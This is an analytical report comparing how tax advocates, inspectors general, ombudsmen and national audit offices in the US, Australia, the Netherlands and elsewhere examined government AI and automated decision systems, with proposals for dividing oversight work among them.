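Before the staff cuts of 2025, TIGTA had urged the IRS to strengthen its internal control of AI. Its report *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (November 2024) recommended that the IRS use traffic logs to find out which outside generative AI sites employees were reaching and block more of them, and that it speed up its new governance structure for AI. The IRS agreed with both recommendations. In a plain-language summary of the report, TIGTA warned that AI built on biased data could amplify existing biases.

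Four months later, the IRS weakened the governance it had agreed to speed up. Its 2024 policy had required a central review of each use of AI. In March 2025 it suspended these reviews in response to changing federal guidance and left oversight to the units using the AI. Its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and stopped checking the quality of inventory entries.

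Staff who built AI left as well. The Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit, which does much of the IRS's AI work, told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, some full time and others as one of several duties. They made up about a tenth of the unit. The technology chief's AI team lost half its staff and paused support for 10 of its 11 projects.

An undated page for *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* on Oversight.gov, a website for inspectors general's reports, lists both of TIGTA's recommendations as open.

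In February 2026 the IRS restored central reviews, but only for parts of its high-impact AI. A team of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers must now confirm that the required safeguards are in place. The policy calls this team independent, but its members are the agency's own experts. The chief data and analytics officer, who must also promote the use of AI, is responsible for setting up the reviews. The team can catch mistakes, but it has fewer protections from management than TAS does.

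The IRS published this policy while it had GAO's draft report for comment. GAO then narrowed one of its recommendations because the policy had already dealt with part of it. The critical draft gave the IRS some reason to fix what it could before the final version came out. Federal guidance also required new policies, however, so the timing may be a coincidence.

TIGTA returned to the subject in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which Targeted News Service dates to 24 September 2026. According to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, the main evidence was that the IRS had documents explaining how it had tested one of five AI uses, but no testing documents for the other four.

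IRS managers said that they had checked whether the data suited each system but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. They may well have done the work, but nobody else can confirm or repeat an undocumented check, and the people who remember it may leave, as many did in 2025. Five cases are also too few to show how common the problem is across an agency with hundreds of AI uses.

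The IRS agreed to standardise its data checks and told TIGTA it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact AI it was already using. Some systems that affect people's rights or access to services had therefore been running without a completed assessment.

The IRS plans to use more AI without adding many staff. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount stayed about where the previous year's cuts had left it.

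### TIGTA's test of the collection chatbot

TIGTA looked much more closely at a small set of tools for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) covers an automated chatbot, which the IRS launched in December 2021, and a live chat with human employees, which taxpayers reach through the chatbot. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI, so TIGTA's results provide little evidence about an assistant that writes its own answers.

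In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some led to a broken link, and others offered a form to download without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate response. It did not recognise "Debit Card", and it answered some terms with computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

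Neither result is a rate of false answers. A correct response with too little detail counted among the 29, and TIGTA does not present its 53 terms as a sample of what taxpayers type. But the test was useful because it was simple. Anyone with a web browser could have run it, yet faults like these remained more than three years after the launch.

The live-chat findings concern human staff and the software that counts their work. The system is supposed to limit each employee to three open chats, but one record showed an employee handling 603 at once. The IRS agreed that this was wrong. Its technical staff thought employees might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the figures because the system takes four hours to close a chat automatically. In December 2025 the IRS and its vendor were still looking for the cause.

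Bad records also made it impossible to tell how often live chat helped people. Employees are supposed to give each finished chat one code for how it ended, but the reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 22,628 more codes than chats. TIGTA calculated that the IRS had resolved 46% of chats. Leaving out the 136,838 that people abandoned before reaching an employee would raise the figure to 58%. Both figures use the IRS's broad definition of "resolved", which includes chats in which the employee referred the taxpayer to another part of the agency.

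The IRS had no performance measures for its chatbots or live chat. It still made live chat permanent in June 2025, after spending about $7.2 million on the two tools over two fiscal years. It had said that live chat saved time and chatbots reduced phone calls, but TIGTA found that the IRS could not substantiate either claim.

When a session ended without leading to live chat, the chatbot asked users two questions about whether the information had helped, then thanked them and said their feedback would help improve the service. But when TIGTA asked for the results, officials said they did not collect or review the answers.

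One finding depended on access to confidential chat transcripts. TIGTA picked 40 employees whose records suggested overlapping chats, read their transcripts, and found that 24 had worked on several chats at once. Twelve of them had done so while chatting with a taxpayer whose identity the system had verified, which raises the risk of sending one person's tax details to another. Managers believed that employees could take only one verified chat at a time, but two employees at different offices told the auditors otherwise.

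### The voicebots

TIGTA left the IRS's voicebots out of its tests. GAO counted 11 voicebots and two chatbots that answered taxpayers' questions. The IRS told GAO that these systems had over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. The totals measure only use, which an agency could easily present as success even though some of those taxpayers may have wanted a person.

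TAS supplied the evidence on what happened next. The voicebots completed only 17% of the calls they took in the 2026 filing season, and neither auditor had an equivalent figure. This low rate suggests that many taxpayers did not get what they needed, but it is imprecise evidence because some people who hung up may have already heard the answer they wanted. The figure also presumably comes from the IRS's own phone records, and the live-chat system that counted 603 conversations at once is a good reason to check such records first.

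TAS has also warned the IRS against offering service only through digital channels, and TIGTA's work supports the warning. Live-chat employees cannot discuss a taxpayer's account until the taxpayer has verified their identity through an online account, which can take 15 to 20 minutes to create. People who have trouble creating one still have to call. Spanish speakers could not type a question to the chatbot.

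AI does not appear in the headings of TAS's 11 objectives for fiscal 2027. That is weak evidence about what TAS will examine, because work on a delayed refund can lead to the automated system that delayed it. For example, TAS's objective on refunds owed to people who have died follows its work on an error in how the IRS processed a form. But neither the headings nor TAS's case codes identify the technology involved, so it is hard for anyone, perhaps including TAS, to compile what TAS knows about AI.

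### The models that choose audits

The IRS's 43 uses of AI for compliance and fraud include the systems that taxpayers are least able to check. By June 2025 the IRS was operating 18 of them. In most cases the AI produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an IRS official decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

GAO described these systems and checked how the IRS recorded them. It did not test whether any of them picks the right returns or treats groups of taxpayers fairly, and it did not ask the IRS to do so in any of its eight recommendations. GAO left this testing out by choice, having already reviewed several individual IRS uses of AI and made recommendations about their design and effectiveness.

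TIGTA got closer in a report on the AI models that select returns for audit. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, TIGTA found that the IRS's models had led to a high percentage of audits that ended with no change in the tax due. These audits waste the agency's time and put taxpayers through the process for nothing. But an overall percentage does not show whether those taxpayers were mostly poor families, small businesses or large companies.

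TIGTA suggested that the IRS could use the results of past audits to improve how it selects returns to audit. This is sensible if the results measure real errors and not just unanswered letters, as in the earlier example. A model that learned to pick people who do not reply would also reduce the number of audits that end without a change, and the IRS could report that as an improvement.

The staff cuts could also make the models worse. IRS officials told GAO that fewer employees would mean fewer audits, and so less data for training models or updating them when tax law changes. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns, because it might no longer have anyone to carry out the audits.

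None of the three overseers' findings described here comes from an independent test of whether these models are accurate and fair.

### The three overseers compared

| | TAS | TIGTA | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are taxpayers getting the help they need? | Do the collection chat tools work, and does the IRS manage the risks of its AI? | What AI does the IRS have, and does it keep track of it and manage it well? |
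| Evidence | Results of calls in the filing season | Hands-on tests, chat statistics, transcripts, interviews and records for five AI uses | Inventories, policies and interviews |
| Time taken | About two months from the April filing deadline to its June report | 22 months for the chat audit | 23 months |
| Main finding | Voicebots completed 17% of their calls | The IRS could not show that its chat tools worked, and lacked test records for four of five AI uses | The inventory had gaps and errors, and the IRS had no plan to replace lost AI skills |
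| Blind spot | Systems whose effects taxpayers cannot recognise | Voicebots, and which taxpayers the audit models select | Whether a given model produces correct or fair results |

### Which differences placement explains

Placement does not seem to explain how long the audits took. TIGTA belongs to the same department as the IRS, yet its chat audit took only a month less than GAO's review of the whole inventory. Both offices followed the government's auditing standards, and both sent the IRS a draft for comment. TAS was faster because its job allows it to publish the results of a filing season without first investigating what caused them.

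TIGTA made up for some of the delay by telling the IRS about the chatbot's faults in June 2025, a year before it published the audit. The IRS says it has corrected the broken links and inadequate responses. GAO could also tell the IRS early when it finds a fault that is easy to fix. Readers outside the IRS still had to wait for the reports, and by then much of the evidence was old. GAO's count of 126 uses was nine months old when it was published.

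Placement had more influence on who chose the subject. GAO acted on a request from two members of the House, one of whom, Terri Sewell, is the senior minority member of a subcommittee that oversees the IRS. TIGTA's chat audit came from its own annual plan, so it did not depend on a legislator's interest in the collection chatbot.

GAO had trouble with other agencies that refused requests from the minority, but the IRS cooperated with this one. GAO saw the internal inventory and interviewed the Treasury's chief information officer, who was also the IRS's official for DOGE. This access may have depended more on the IRS's willingness to cooperate than on GAO's legal powers, which were the same at the agencies that refused.

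The President can dismiss TIGTA's head, which might have made TIGTA reluctant to criticise, but its published work shows no obvious sign of this. TIGTA reported that the collection function had lost a fifth of its live-chat employees and that taxpayers might wait longer as a result. However, a cautious inspector general could avoid conflict by leaving the most sensitive systems out of its audit plan, and readers could not tell this from published reports. It was GAO that reported the missing criminal-investigation tools and explained in detail how the staff cuts had damaged the IRS's work on AI.

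Because GAO works for Congress, it has the advantage that it can direct recommendations to bodies above the IRS, but it addressed all eight of its recommendations to the IRS Commissioner. IRS officials told GAO that a hiring freeze stopped them from replacing lost AI staff and from using a special authority to hire data scientists directly. The IRS also had to follow a government-wide limit of one new employee for every four who left. Yet on staffing, GAO asked only that the IRS identify the skills it needs and plan how to close the gaps.

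The offices' mandates explain most of the differences in what they examined. TAS exists to help taxpayers, so it noticed when callers could not get an answer. GAO was asked how the IRS uses and manages AI in general, which led it to the inventory. TIGTA could have tested the voicebots as well as the chatbot, and GAO could have tested an audit model, but each decided how much to examine with the time and staff it had.

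The IRS's replies reveal little about which office has more influence, because it agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, all nine in TIGTA's chat audit and both from November 2024. Agreeing did not always commit the IRS to much. When TIGTA asked for standards to measure whether the chat tools work, the IRS promised to look for potential measures and then "make recommendations based on the results of that evaluation".

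The IRS's shortage of staff and records affects all three overseers, regardless of where they are placed. Employees who understood particular contracts and AI projects left at short notice, and those who remained struggled to answer questions about that work. TAS cannot find out what taxpayers thought of the chatbot if the IRS never kept their answers. TIGTA and GAO have much stronger rights to the agency's records, but they cannot obtain test results that nobody recorded.

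## Automated systems examined by an ombudsman and by national auditors

No external ombudsman examined the IRS's AI, but one spent about ten years, on and off, examining an automated system at Revenue NSW, which collects taxes, fines and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales. When someone leaves a fine unpaid after at least three notices, Revenue NSW can send their bank a *garnishee order*, which requires the bank to pay the debt from their account, much as an IRS levy does. Only courts used to make these orders, but Revenue NSW has had the power since 1998 and does not have to warn the debtor before using it.

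### Complaints about empty accounts

The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) describes how the agency's orders against the bank accounts of people with unpaid fines rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to 1,517,748 in 2017–18, as the agency automated the process. Staff prepared the orders by hand in 2010–11. The agency began sending them to banks electronically around 2013, and in January 2016 it let software make the decision as well. One program held the details of people with unpaid fines, and another applied rules to choose whose accounts to target, excluding, for example, anyone known to have died. Every night the system sent the banks a file with thousands of names.

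Some people learned of an order when they could not pay for their groceries, and others could not buy a bus ticket home. Many objected that the bank had taken everything they had, though they did not dispute the fine. Revenue NSW would refund $100 to people in hardship, and some of its staff suggested borrowing the rest from relatives.

The Ombudsman learned a lot about the harm from these complaints but nothing about the software. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study attached to a report to parliament, neither the office nor the complainants knew at first that an automated system was involved. The office found out by asking Revenue NSW detailed questions.

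| Financial year | Complaints | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 90 | Revenue NSW was sending more orders electronically |
| 2014–15 | 220 | It had not adopted the Ombudsman's first suggestions |
| 2015–16 | 214 | Software began issuing orders; the Ombudsman opened an investigation |
| 2016–17 | 118 | Revenue NSW told banks to leave a minimum balance |
| 2017–18 | 96 | It issued 1.5 million orders |
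| 2018–19 | 40 | It exempted people a model judged vulnerable, then added human approval |

In 2017–18 the Ombudsman received one complaint for about every 15,800 orders. That ratio overstates how many people were harmed but did not complain, because the agency could send several orders about one debtor, and some orders presumably yielded no money.

### Fewer complaints and the same legal fault

By mid-2014 the Ombudsman had formally suggested that Revenue NSW leave some money in every account and accept hardship as a reason for a refund. The agency began to review its refund policy but adopted neither suggestion in 2014 or 2015. In March 2016 the Ombudsman opened a formal investigation, and five months later Revenue NSW told banks to leave at least $447.70. It also stopped charging a $65 fee each time it sent an order, published a hardship policy and started using the model that exempts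 vulnerable people. Revenue NSW points out that other public bodies had also been pressing for some of these changes.

Complaints fell by more than 80% between 2014–15 and 2018–19, although Revenue NSW was by then issuing over 1.6 million orders a year. The orders had become less harsh but were still unlawful. The state's Fines Act allows an order only if the head of the agency, or an official acting for them, is "satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement. The software checked the conditions, but no official considered them, so this requirement was not met. Debtors could not have discovered this from their bank statements, so the fall in complaints made the system look fixed.

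The Ombudsman raised the problem in December 2018 and suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice. The agency added a human step instead. From March 2019 an official received a summary of each list with a row of traffic-light indicators, and approved the orders if every light was green. The Ombudsman closed the investigation in May. When the office checked in November, Revenue NSW had sought no legal advice because the agency believed the human step made it unnecessary.

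The traffic lights were a weak check. The software had already applied the same rules when it chose the names, so the lights were almost always green. They could reveal a coding error, but not a circumstance that the rules ignored.

### The Ombudsman gets its own lawyers

The NSW Ombudsman then asked the senior barrister James Emmett and a colleague whether the system was lawful. The Ombudsman and Revenue NSW first agreed on a written description of how it worked, which meant the agency could not later say the lawyers had misunderstood the software. In October 2020 the barristers advised that the orders had been unlawful until March 2019 and that the traffic lights had not fully fixed the problem. The Ombudsman gave Revenue NSW the opinion the next month and published it in a report to parliament in November 2021.

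The opinion led Revenue NSW to revise the approval form in May 2021, before the opinion was published. After the report came out, the agency finally obtained its own written legal advice from the state's Crown Solicitor and revised the form again. By March 2022 officials had to tick a box confirming that they were satisfied. Emmett advised in May 2023 that this was still not enough. Revenue NSW suspended the system, the Ombudsman opened a second investigation, and the state's Solicitor General advised that the current version complied with the law.

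Both sets of lawyers agreed that software cannot be "satisfied" and that an official may approve many orders in one batch. But Emmett thought the official should ask whether another measure, such as seizing property, would suit the case better. The Solicitor General thought the law did not require this comparison, partly because officials have so many decisions to make.

The NSW Ombudsman accepted the Solicitor General's view, since no court had settled the question and an agency can reasonably rely on its own state's senior lawyer. But he warned against circular reasoning. Revenue NSW makes so many decisions because it automated them, so their number is not evidence of what parliament intended in 1996. The same objection applies to any agency that defends a minimal human check by saying that a thorough one would take too long.

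In April 2024 the Ombudsman found that the system had been contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. For the period from then until March 2022, he found only that Revenue NSW's conduct was "wrong", because its forms did not give officials a clear basis for their decisions or record their reasoning. Revenue NSW insisted that the officials had understood what they were approving, and the Ombudsman had no testimony from them to contradict this. Interviewing a few of them might have settled the matter. He made no adverse finding about the system after March 2022.

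The NSW Government promised to carry out all his recommendations, which included reminding banks to leave protected welfare payments alone and telling the public how to challenge an order. In its announcement, it attributed the unlawful system to the previous government. As with Equitable Life in Britain, a change of government probably made the findings easier to accept.

The Ombudsman did not recommend that Revenue NSW return the money it had taken unlawfully. The debtors still owed their fines, so even a successful court challenge would have gained them little. The Ombudsman concluded that such a challenge was unlikely, which left his office as one of the few bodies that could hold the agency to the law.

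Being outside the agency helped the ombudsman's office. Unlike the US Taxpayer Advocate, it could hire its own lawyers, and it could publish their opinion. It could also return to a case it had closed. But it could not stop an order, and the unlawful version of the system ran for more than three years. An advocate inside Revenue NSW might have asked before 2016 who would make the decision once the software took over. The long legal dispute mainly produced a better form, and the minimum balance probably helped most debtors more.

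### The model that decides who is vulnerable

The Ombudsman's investigation excluded one part of the system, the machine-learning model that exempts vulnerable people. Revenue NSW trained it on the records of 60,000 people staff had already judged eligible for a refund. It then removed from the list anyone whose vulnerability score was above 35%. The agency reported that, in a 2018 test on 250,000 people, the model was 96% accurate in identifying those staff would have considered vulnerable.

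The training data may have a serious gap. If staff mostly assessed people who had asked for their money back, the model learned to recognize vulnerable people who ask for help. People too ill or too intimidated to contact the agency may look different in the data, and they would also be missing from the Ombudsman's complaints.

The Audit Office of NSW later examined this model as part of a wider audit. Its report, *Revenue NSW’s administration of hardship assistance* (2025), reported that the model's accuracy had fallen from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. Revenue NSW had never decided how accurate the model needed to be, so nobody could say whether 83% was acceptable. The agency's tests also no longer checked the model against staff judgments, which makes the newer figures hard to compare with the one from 2018.

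An overall accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 100 people in every 1,000 are vulnerable. A model that misses all 100 and wrongly exempts 70 others is 83% accurate. A model that finds all 100 but wrongly exempts 170 others is also 83% accurate. The first gives vulnerable people no protection, while the second mainly costs the state some revenue.

The auditors took the accuracy figures from Revenue NSW's own test documents rather than running their own test, but they still found a decline that complaints had not revealed. They also found that the agency had not updated its risk assessment for the garnishee system since 2023 or repeated its 2021 ethics assessment of the model. They asked the department to document its accuracy expectations by October 2026.

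The same audit covered the Hardship Review Board, which hears appeals from people whom Revenue NSW has refused help. Its members are the heads of three departments or their delegates, and one of those departments contains Revenue NSW. The board called itself independent on its website, which the auditors said was incorrect. Despite its close ties to the agency, the board was clearly willing to change Revenue NSW's decisions. In 2024–25 it varied or overturned 20 of the 26 it considered, though most of the variations were modest and gave someone a new or updated payment plan.

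Overseers still lack a full list of the state's automated systems. When the Ombudsman reported in 2021, agencies did not have to tell parliament about such systems, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. The Ombudsman later commissioned researchers to map them (NSW Ombudsman, *Introduction and Brief Observations*), but the resulting list contains only those that organisations chose to identify. An audit of 26 of the state's largest agencies found that many did not consistently register their uses of AI, according to *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* (Gliddon, August 2026).

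### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch legislative audit office, began examining algorithms without waiting for complaints. It first worked out what a public body should be able to show about any algorithm it uses, because the government had no list of such basic requirements, and set out the resulting framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court also found that the government designed its algorithms around its own interests more than those of citizens. It reported that auditors could analyse the algorithms it had examined, which were not "black boxes" (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021).

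The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use at the time. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Court chose them for their impact on people and businesses, for the risk of irresponsible use, and to cover different kinds of algorithm in different fields. They ranged from simple record matching to partly automated decisions. The full Dutch report, by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Court's Dutch name), lists five areas of assessment: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

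The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine government algorithms met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Match traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Passed |
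| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Check benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Check whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: no agreement with its contractor on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judge the quality of passport photographs | Failed: the same problem, and it could not verify the results itself |
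| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Award pandemic support to businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Award housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

The passport case shows why contracts matter. An algorithm that judges photographs may reject people with some skin tones or facial features more often than others, but the office had outsourced the work and could not check whether it was discriminating.

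The IT failures were less dramatic but more common. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone could have altered the data, and these organisations might not have been able to find out who.

The Court deliberately looked for risk, so six failures out of nine cannot be taken as an estimate for the Dutch government as a whole. A pass also does not prove that an algorithm decides correctly. The Court's summaries give no error rate for any of the nine, and most of the reported failures concern how organisations controlled their algorithms. For example, the Court established that the police had not checked whether their forecasts were fair, which leaves open whether they were.

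The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action. The Court found the responses of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with what the state secretary intended. It asked the responsible minister to intervene.

The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

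### Dutch audits since 2022

The Court has continued to audit algorithms. In February 2025 the Dutch interior ministry told parliament, in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that the Court was examining three algorithms in its annual audit, as in previous years. The Court announced work on algorithms at Customs and the police for its audit of 2025, and published that audit on 20 May 2026 (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). Repeated audits let the Court return to organisations whose first response was poor, such as the police.

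The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in current or past use. They had entered only 5% of these in the public Algorithm Register. They said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433 systems. The Court concluded that organisations have an incentive to rate their own systems as low risk. An auditor who uses those ratings to choose what to test could therefore miss some of the worst systems.

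DutchNews.nl (2026) reported on a more technical examination by another Dutch overseer, whose inspectors studied the algorithms that the probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year to help estimate whether someone will reoffend. Judges use the resulting reports in sentencing and in decisions on early release. The inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time. Since 2018 the service had been using the formula for suspects on convicted people, and vice versa. The calculation also ignored serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

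A review of contracts and access rights would probably have missed the swapped formulas, because finding them required comparing the formula the software used with the one it should have used. The people affected also had little reason to complain, because the mistake mostly made the estimated risk too low.

### Twelve audit offices and one questionnaire

EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices, ran the largest of these exercises. It was a *parallel audit*, in which several offices ask the same questions in their own countries, and it tested no individual models. The participants were the audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), who coordinated the work, announced the final report on 30 March 2026. The Comptroller is also Israel's ombudsman,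 so Israel combines two of the outside positions in one office.

The subject was whether governments were prepared for AI. According to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the offices voted on what to cover and settled on nine topics:

- national strategy, budgets and regulatory guidelines;
- infrastructure, data and information security;
- government projects, skilled staff and software for local languages.

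They turned these into more than 92 questions, some with yes-or-no answers, some asking for figures and some open. The coordinators then grouped the open answers under common terms to compare them.

| Question | What the countries reported |
|---|---|
| Does a body have responsibility for overseeing AI? | Yes, in all of them |
| Has the government published guidelines on AI? | Yes, in roughly half |
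| Is there a clearly defined AI budget? | Yes, in fewer than half |
| Does the government rely on outside cloud providers? | Yes, in all of them |
| Is there a shortage of AI experts? | Yes, in all of them |

The gap between the first two rows is the most useful finding for oversight. Every country had put somebody in charge, but about half had not published guidelines that an official or an auditor could apply. The auditors also found that ethical requirements were often only general principles, with no consistent way to test whether a system complied. Governments tended to measure whether AI made them more efficient, and gave less attention to service quality, model performance and risk.

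These results are broad and fairly shallow. Some offices could not get answers to every question, and countries used different definitions. A government could answer all 92 questions well and still use a model that unfairly selects poor people for audit. The exercise is better at showing where a later test would fail for lack of documents, money or staff.

### The examinations compared

The most recent ombudsman case is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 investigation of Australia's automatic benefit cancellations. As in the New South Wales case, software made a decision that the law had left to a person. Neither ombudsman tested a model that had learned from data.

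| Examination | Trigger | Technical depth | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSW Ombudsman, garnishee orders | Complaints | Traced the rules and the approval step; left out the learned model | Eight years from the first investigation to the final findings | Contributed to a minimum balance, a hardship policy and human approval |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, benefit cancellations | The department came forward | Examined whether the automation followed the law | Six months from announcement to first report | The department had already paused the cancellations |
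| Audit Office of NSW, vulnerability model | A wider audit of hardship assistance | Reviewed the agency's own accuracy tests | Reported in October 2025, seven years after the model's launch | Asked for accuracy targets and current risk assessments |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, nine algorithms | Its own risk analysis | Checked controls, data, privacy and bias safeguards | 16 months after it published its framework | A promise of action, with a poor response from two organisations |
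| EUROSAI, 12 countries | A proposal from Israel's audit office | Tested no models | 22 months from first meeting to publication | Recommendations to governments |

The eight years in the first row include a long gap between investigations and much argument between lawyers. People began to benefit financially within months of the formal investigation. The six months in the second row exclude the time before the department told the Ombudsman anything. Neither figure measures how quickly an ombudsman can work when it knows what to look for.

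How an inquiry began seems to have shaped its findings more than who carried it out. The Ombudsman, responding to complaints, looked first at hardship and only later at the law. The Dutch auditors started from a list of requirements and found that safeguards were missing, which no member of the public could have seen. The Dutch inspectors examined the calculation itself and found that it was wrong. Audit offices could also examine calculations, but in these cases, as at the IRS, auditors mostly checked whether the agency had done its own tests.

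These cases are a poor basis for ranking the offices. They come from countries with different laws, and a program that applies fixed rules to unpaid fines is much easier to examine than a model that predicts behaviour. The cases are also known because an overseer acted and published. An ombudsman who never noticed a faulty system, or an auditor who chose not to look, leaves no report to compare. Genaro-Moya and colleagues observe that few studies have examined how external overseers are adapting to AI, so research offers little help.

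Revenue NSW comes closest to a fair comparison because two outside offices examined it, but they looked at different parts of one system. The Ombudsman asked who was making the decision, and the auditors asked how well the agency could identify the people it was meant to spare. Neither office examined the model that protects vulnerable debtors for seven years after its launch.

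## Dividing the work among the three placements

Adding overseers will not prevent gaps like the one at Revenue NSW unless somebody decides who does what. A government with an embedded advocate, an external ombudsman and an audit office can give each task to the office best placed to do it, and set up ways for the offices to share what they learn.

### Four tasks and who should lead them

| Task | Lead | What the lead needs from the others |
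|---|---|---|
| Urgent help for one person | Embedded advocate | Warnings about known faults, and somewhere to turn if the agency refuses |
| Review before launch | Embedded advocate | The auditors' tests, and the ombudsman's record of what went wrong elsewhere |
| Investigating a pattern of complaints | External ombudsman | The advocate's case data and the auditors' testing skills |
| Government-wide check | Audit office | Complaint data to show where to look, and caseworkers who know the process |

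Urgent help is the easiest task to assign, because an embedded advocate can often get a decision paused or reversed the same day. The government-wide check is nearly as easy to assign, because a legislative auditor can ask every department the same questions.

Either the embedded advocate or the ombudsman could handle a pattern of complaints. The advocate sees more cases from its own agency and may notice the pattern first, as TAS did with refunds owed to people who had died. The advocate should probably keep the problem while the agency cooperates. The ombudsman is better placed to handle it once the agency disputes the fault, or when two agencies have bought the same faulty product.

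Review before launch is the hardest task to assign. Auditors know more about testing, but auditing a decision while officials are still making it can interfere with it. Rabin (2026), in *The State Comptroller*, calls this risk the main argument against *real-time auditing*, in which auditors publish findings before the audited action is complete. Israel's State Comptroller, who heads the national audit office, has done such audits since the 1970s, but guidelines from 2018 reserve them for exceptional cases. The guidelines require auditors to weigh, among other things, whether an early audit could prevent serious or irreversible damage, whether it could still affect the result, and what harm it might do.

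These criteria would suit AI systems well. The advocate could review every high-impact system before launch, using tests published by the auditors. The auditors could step in early only where a mistake would be hard to undo. The advocate should publish the test results instead of endorsing the system, so that it is easier to criticise the system later.

### Passing on cases and complaint data

The Audit Office of NSW and the NSW Ombudsman have a written agreement, the *Information sharing and complaint referral Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* (2025). An office that wants to share information from a complaint first describes it in general terms, and the other office replies whether it reasonably needs the information for its work. Either office can also let the other attend an investigation or hearing.

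Under the agreement, neither office can refer a complaint to the other or share sensitive personal information without the complainant's express consent. Sensitive information includes anything about the complainant's health, religion, or ethnic or racial origin. These protections are sensible, but they cover some of the details that would reveal whether an AI system treats one group worse than others. The Audit Office also remains bound by its own secrecy laws, so information probably flows more easily from the Ombudsman to the auditors than in the other direction.

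Northern Ireland has gone further by making consultation a legal duty. The Northern Ireland Audit Office publishes its protocol with the Public Services Ombudsman under the mistaken title *MOU between NIAO C&AG and C&AG Ireland*. If the Ombudsman thinks the auditors could investigate a matter, she must consult them. She may then share information, cooperate in the investigation and coordinate the report, which allows something close to a joint investigation. Outside the protocol she has no general power to share information with the auditors. She normally shares complaint details without names.

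The Northern Irish offices have also agreed to share their plans for future work and to aim to meet at least twice a year. This may matter more than the rules on individual complaints. If the ombudsman learns in January that the auditors will examine a benefits system in June, she can tell them what people have been complaining about, and they can use that to choose their questions.

All of this is evidence of what the offices intended. They could sign such agreements and still rarely speak to each other.

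### Letting the inside office raise the alarm

These agreements connect two outside offices. An embedded advocate also needs a way to alert one of them without asking the agency's permission, and protection if the agency retaliates.

Israel has part of this arrangement. Its ombudsman can protect public employees who suffer for exposing corruption or serious breaches of the law, and internal auditors who suffer for doing their jobs. Rabin explains that the ombudsman can cancel a dismissal, award compensation or move the employee to another post. These orders are binding, unlike the ombudsman's ordinary recommendations. The office also keeps in touch with complaint staff inside government. In December 2025 it hosted complaint managers from ministries, statutory authorities and state-owned companies, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *The Ombudsman Office Hosted a Roundtable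 Conference for Public Sector Ombudspersons*.

A law could let embedded advocates send a short notice of a suspected fault to the ombudsman or auditors without clearance, and let an outside body reverse any punishment for doing so. In the United States this would be a small step, since the National Taxpayer Advocate already reports to Congress without prior review. The notice could describe the system without including taxpayers' details, which would avoid most of the problem of tax secrecy.

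### One office for complaints and audits

Another way to connect two offices is to merge them. Israel's State Comptroller has also been the ombudsman since 1971, and Rabin writes that no other state auditor holds both posts. An investigator who finds a systematic fault behind one person's complaint can pass it to auditors in the same organisation, and complaint staff can use information the auditors have collected. The Office of the State Comptroller and Ombudsman's *An Essential Pillar of Democracy* reports that accumulated complaints have led to an audit more than once.

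The office receives enough complaints to find patterns. It received over 30,000 in 2025, twice as many as seven years earlier, and found 56% justified, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *The State Comptroller and Ombudsman presented the Ombudsman Annual Report* (2026). About 7,000 concerned day-care subsidies for working parents, and 91% of those were justified. The ombudsman explained the deficiencies to the Labor Ministry in letters and meetings (Office of the State Comptroller and Ombudsman, *Ombudsman Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The ministry replied that it had since clarified its procedures and was answering inquiries promptly.

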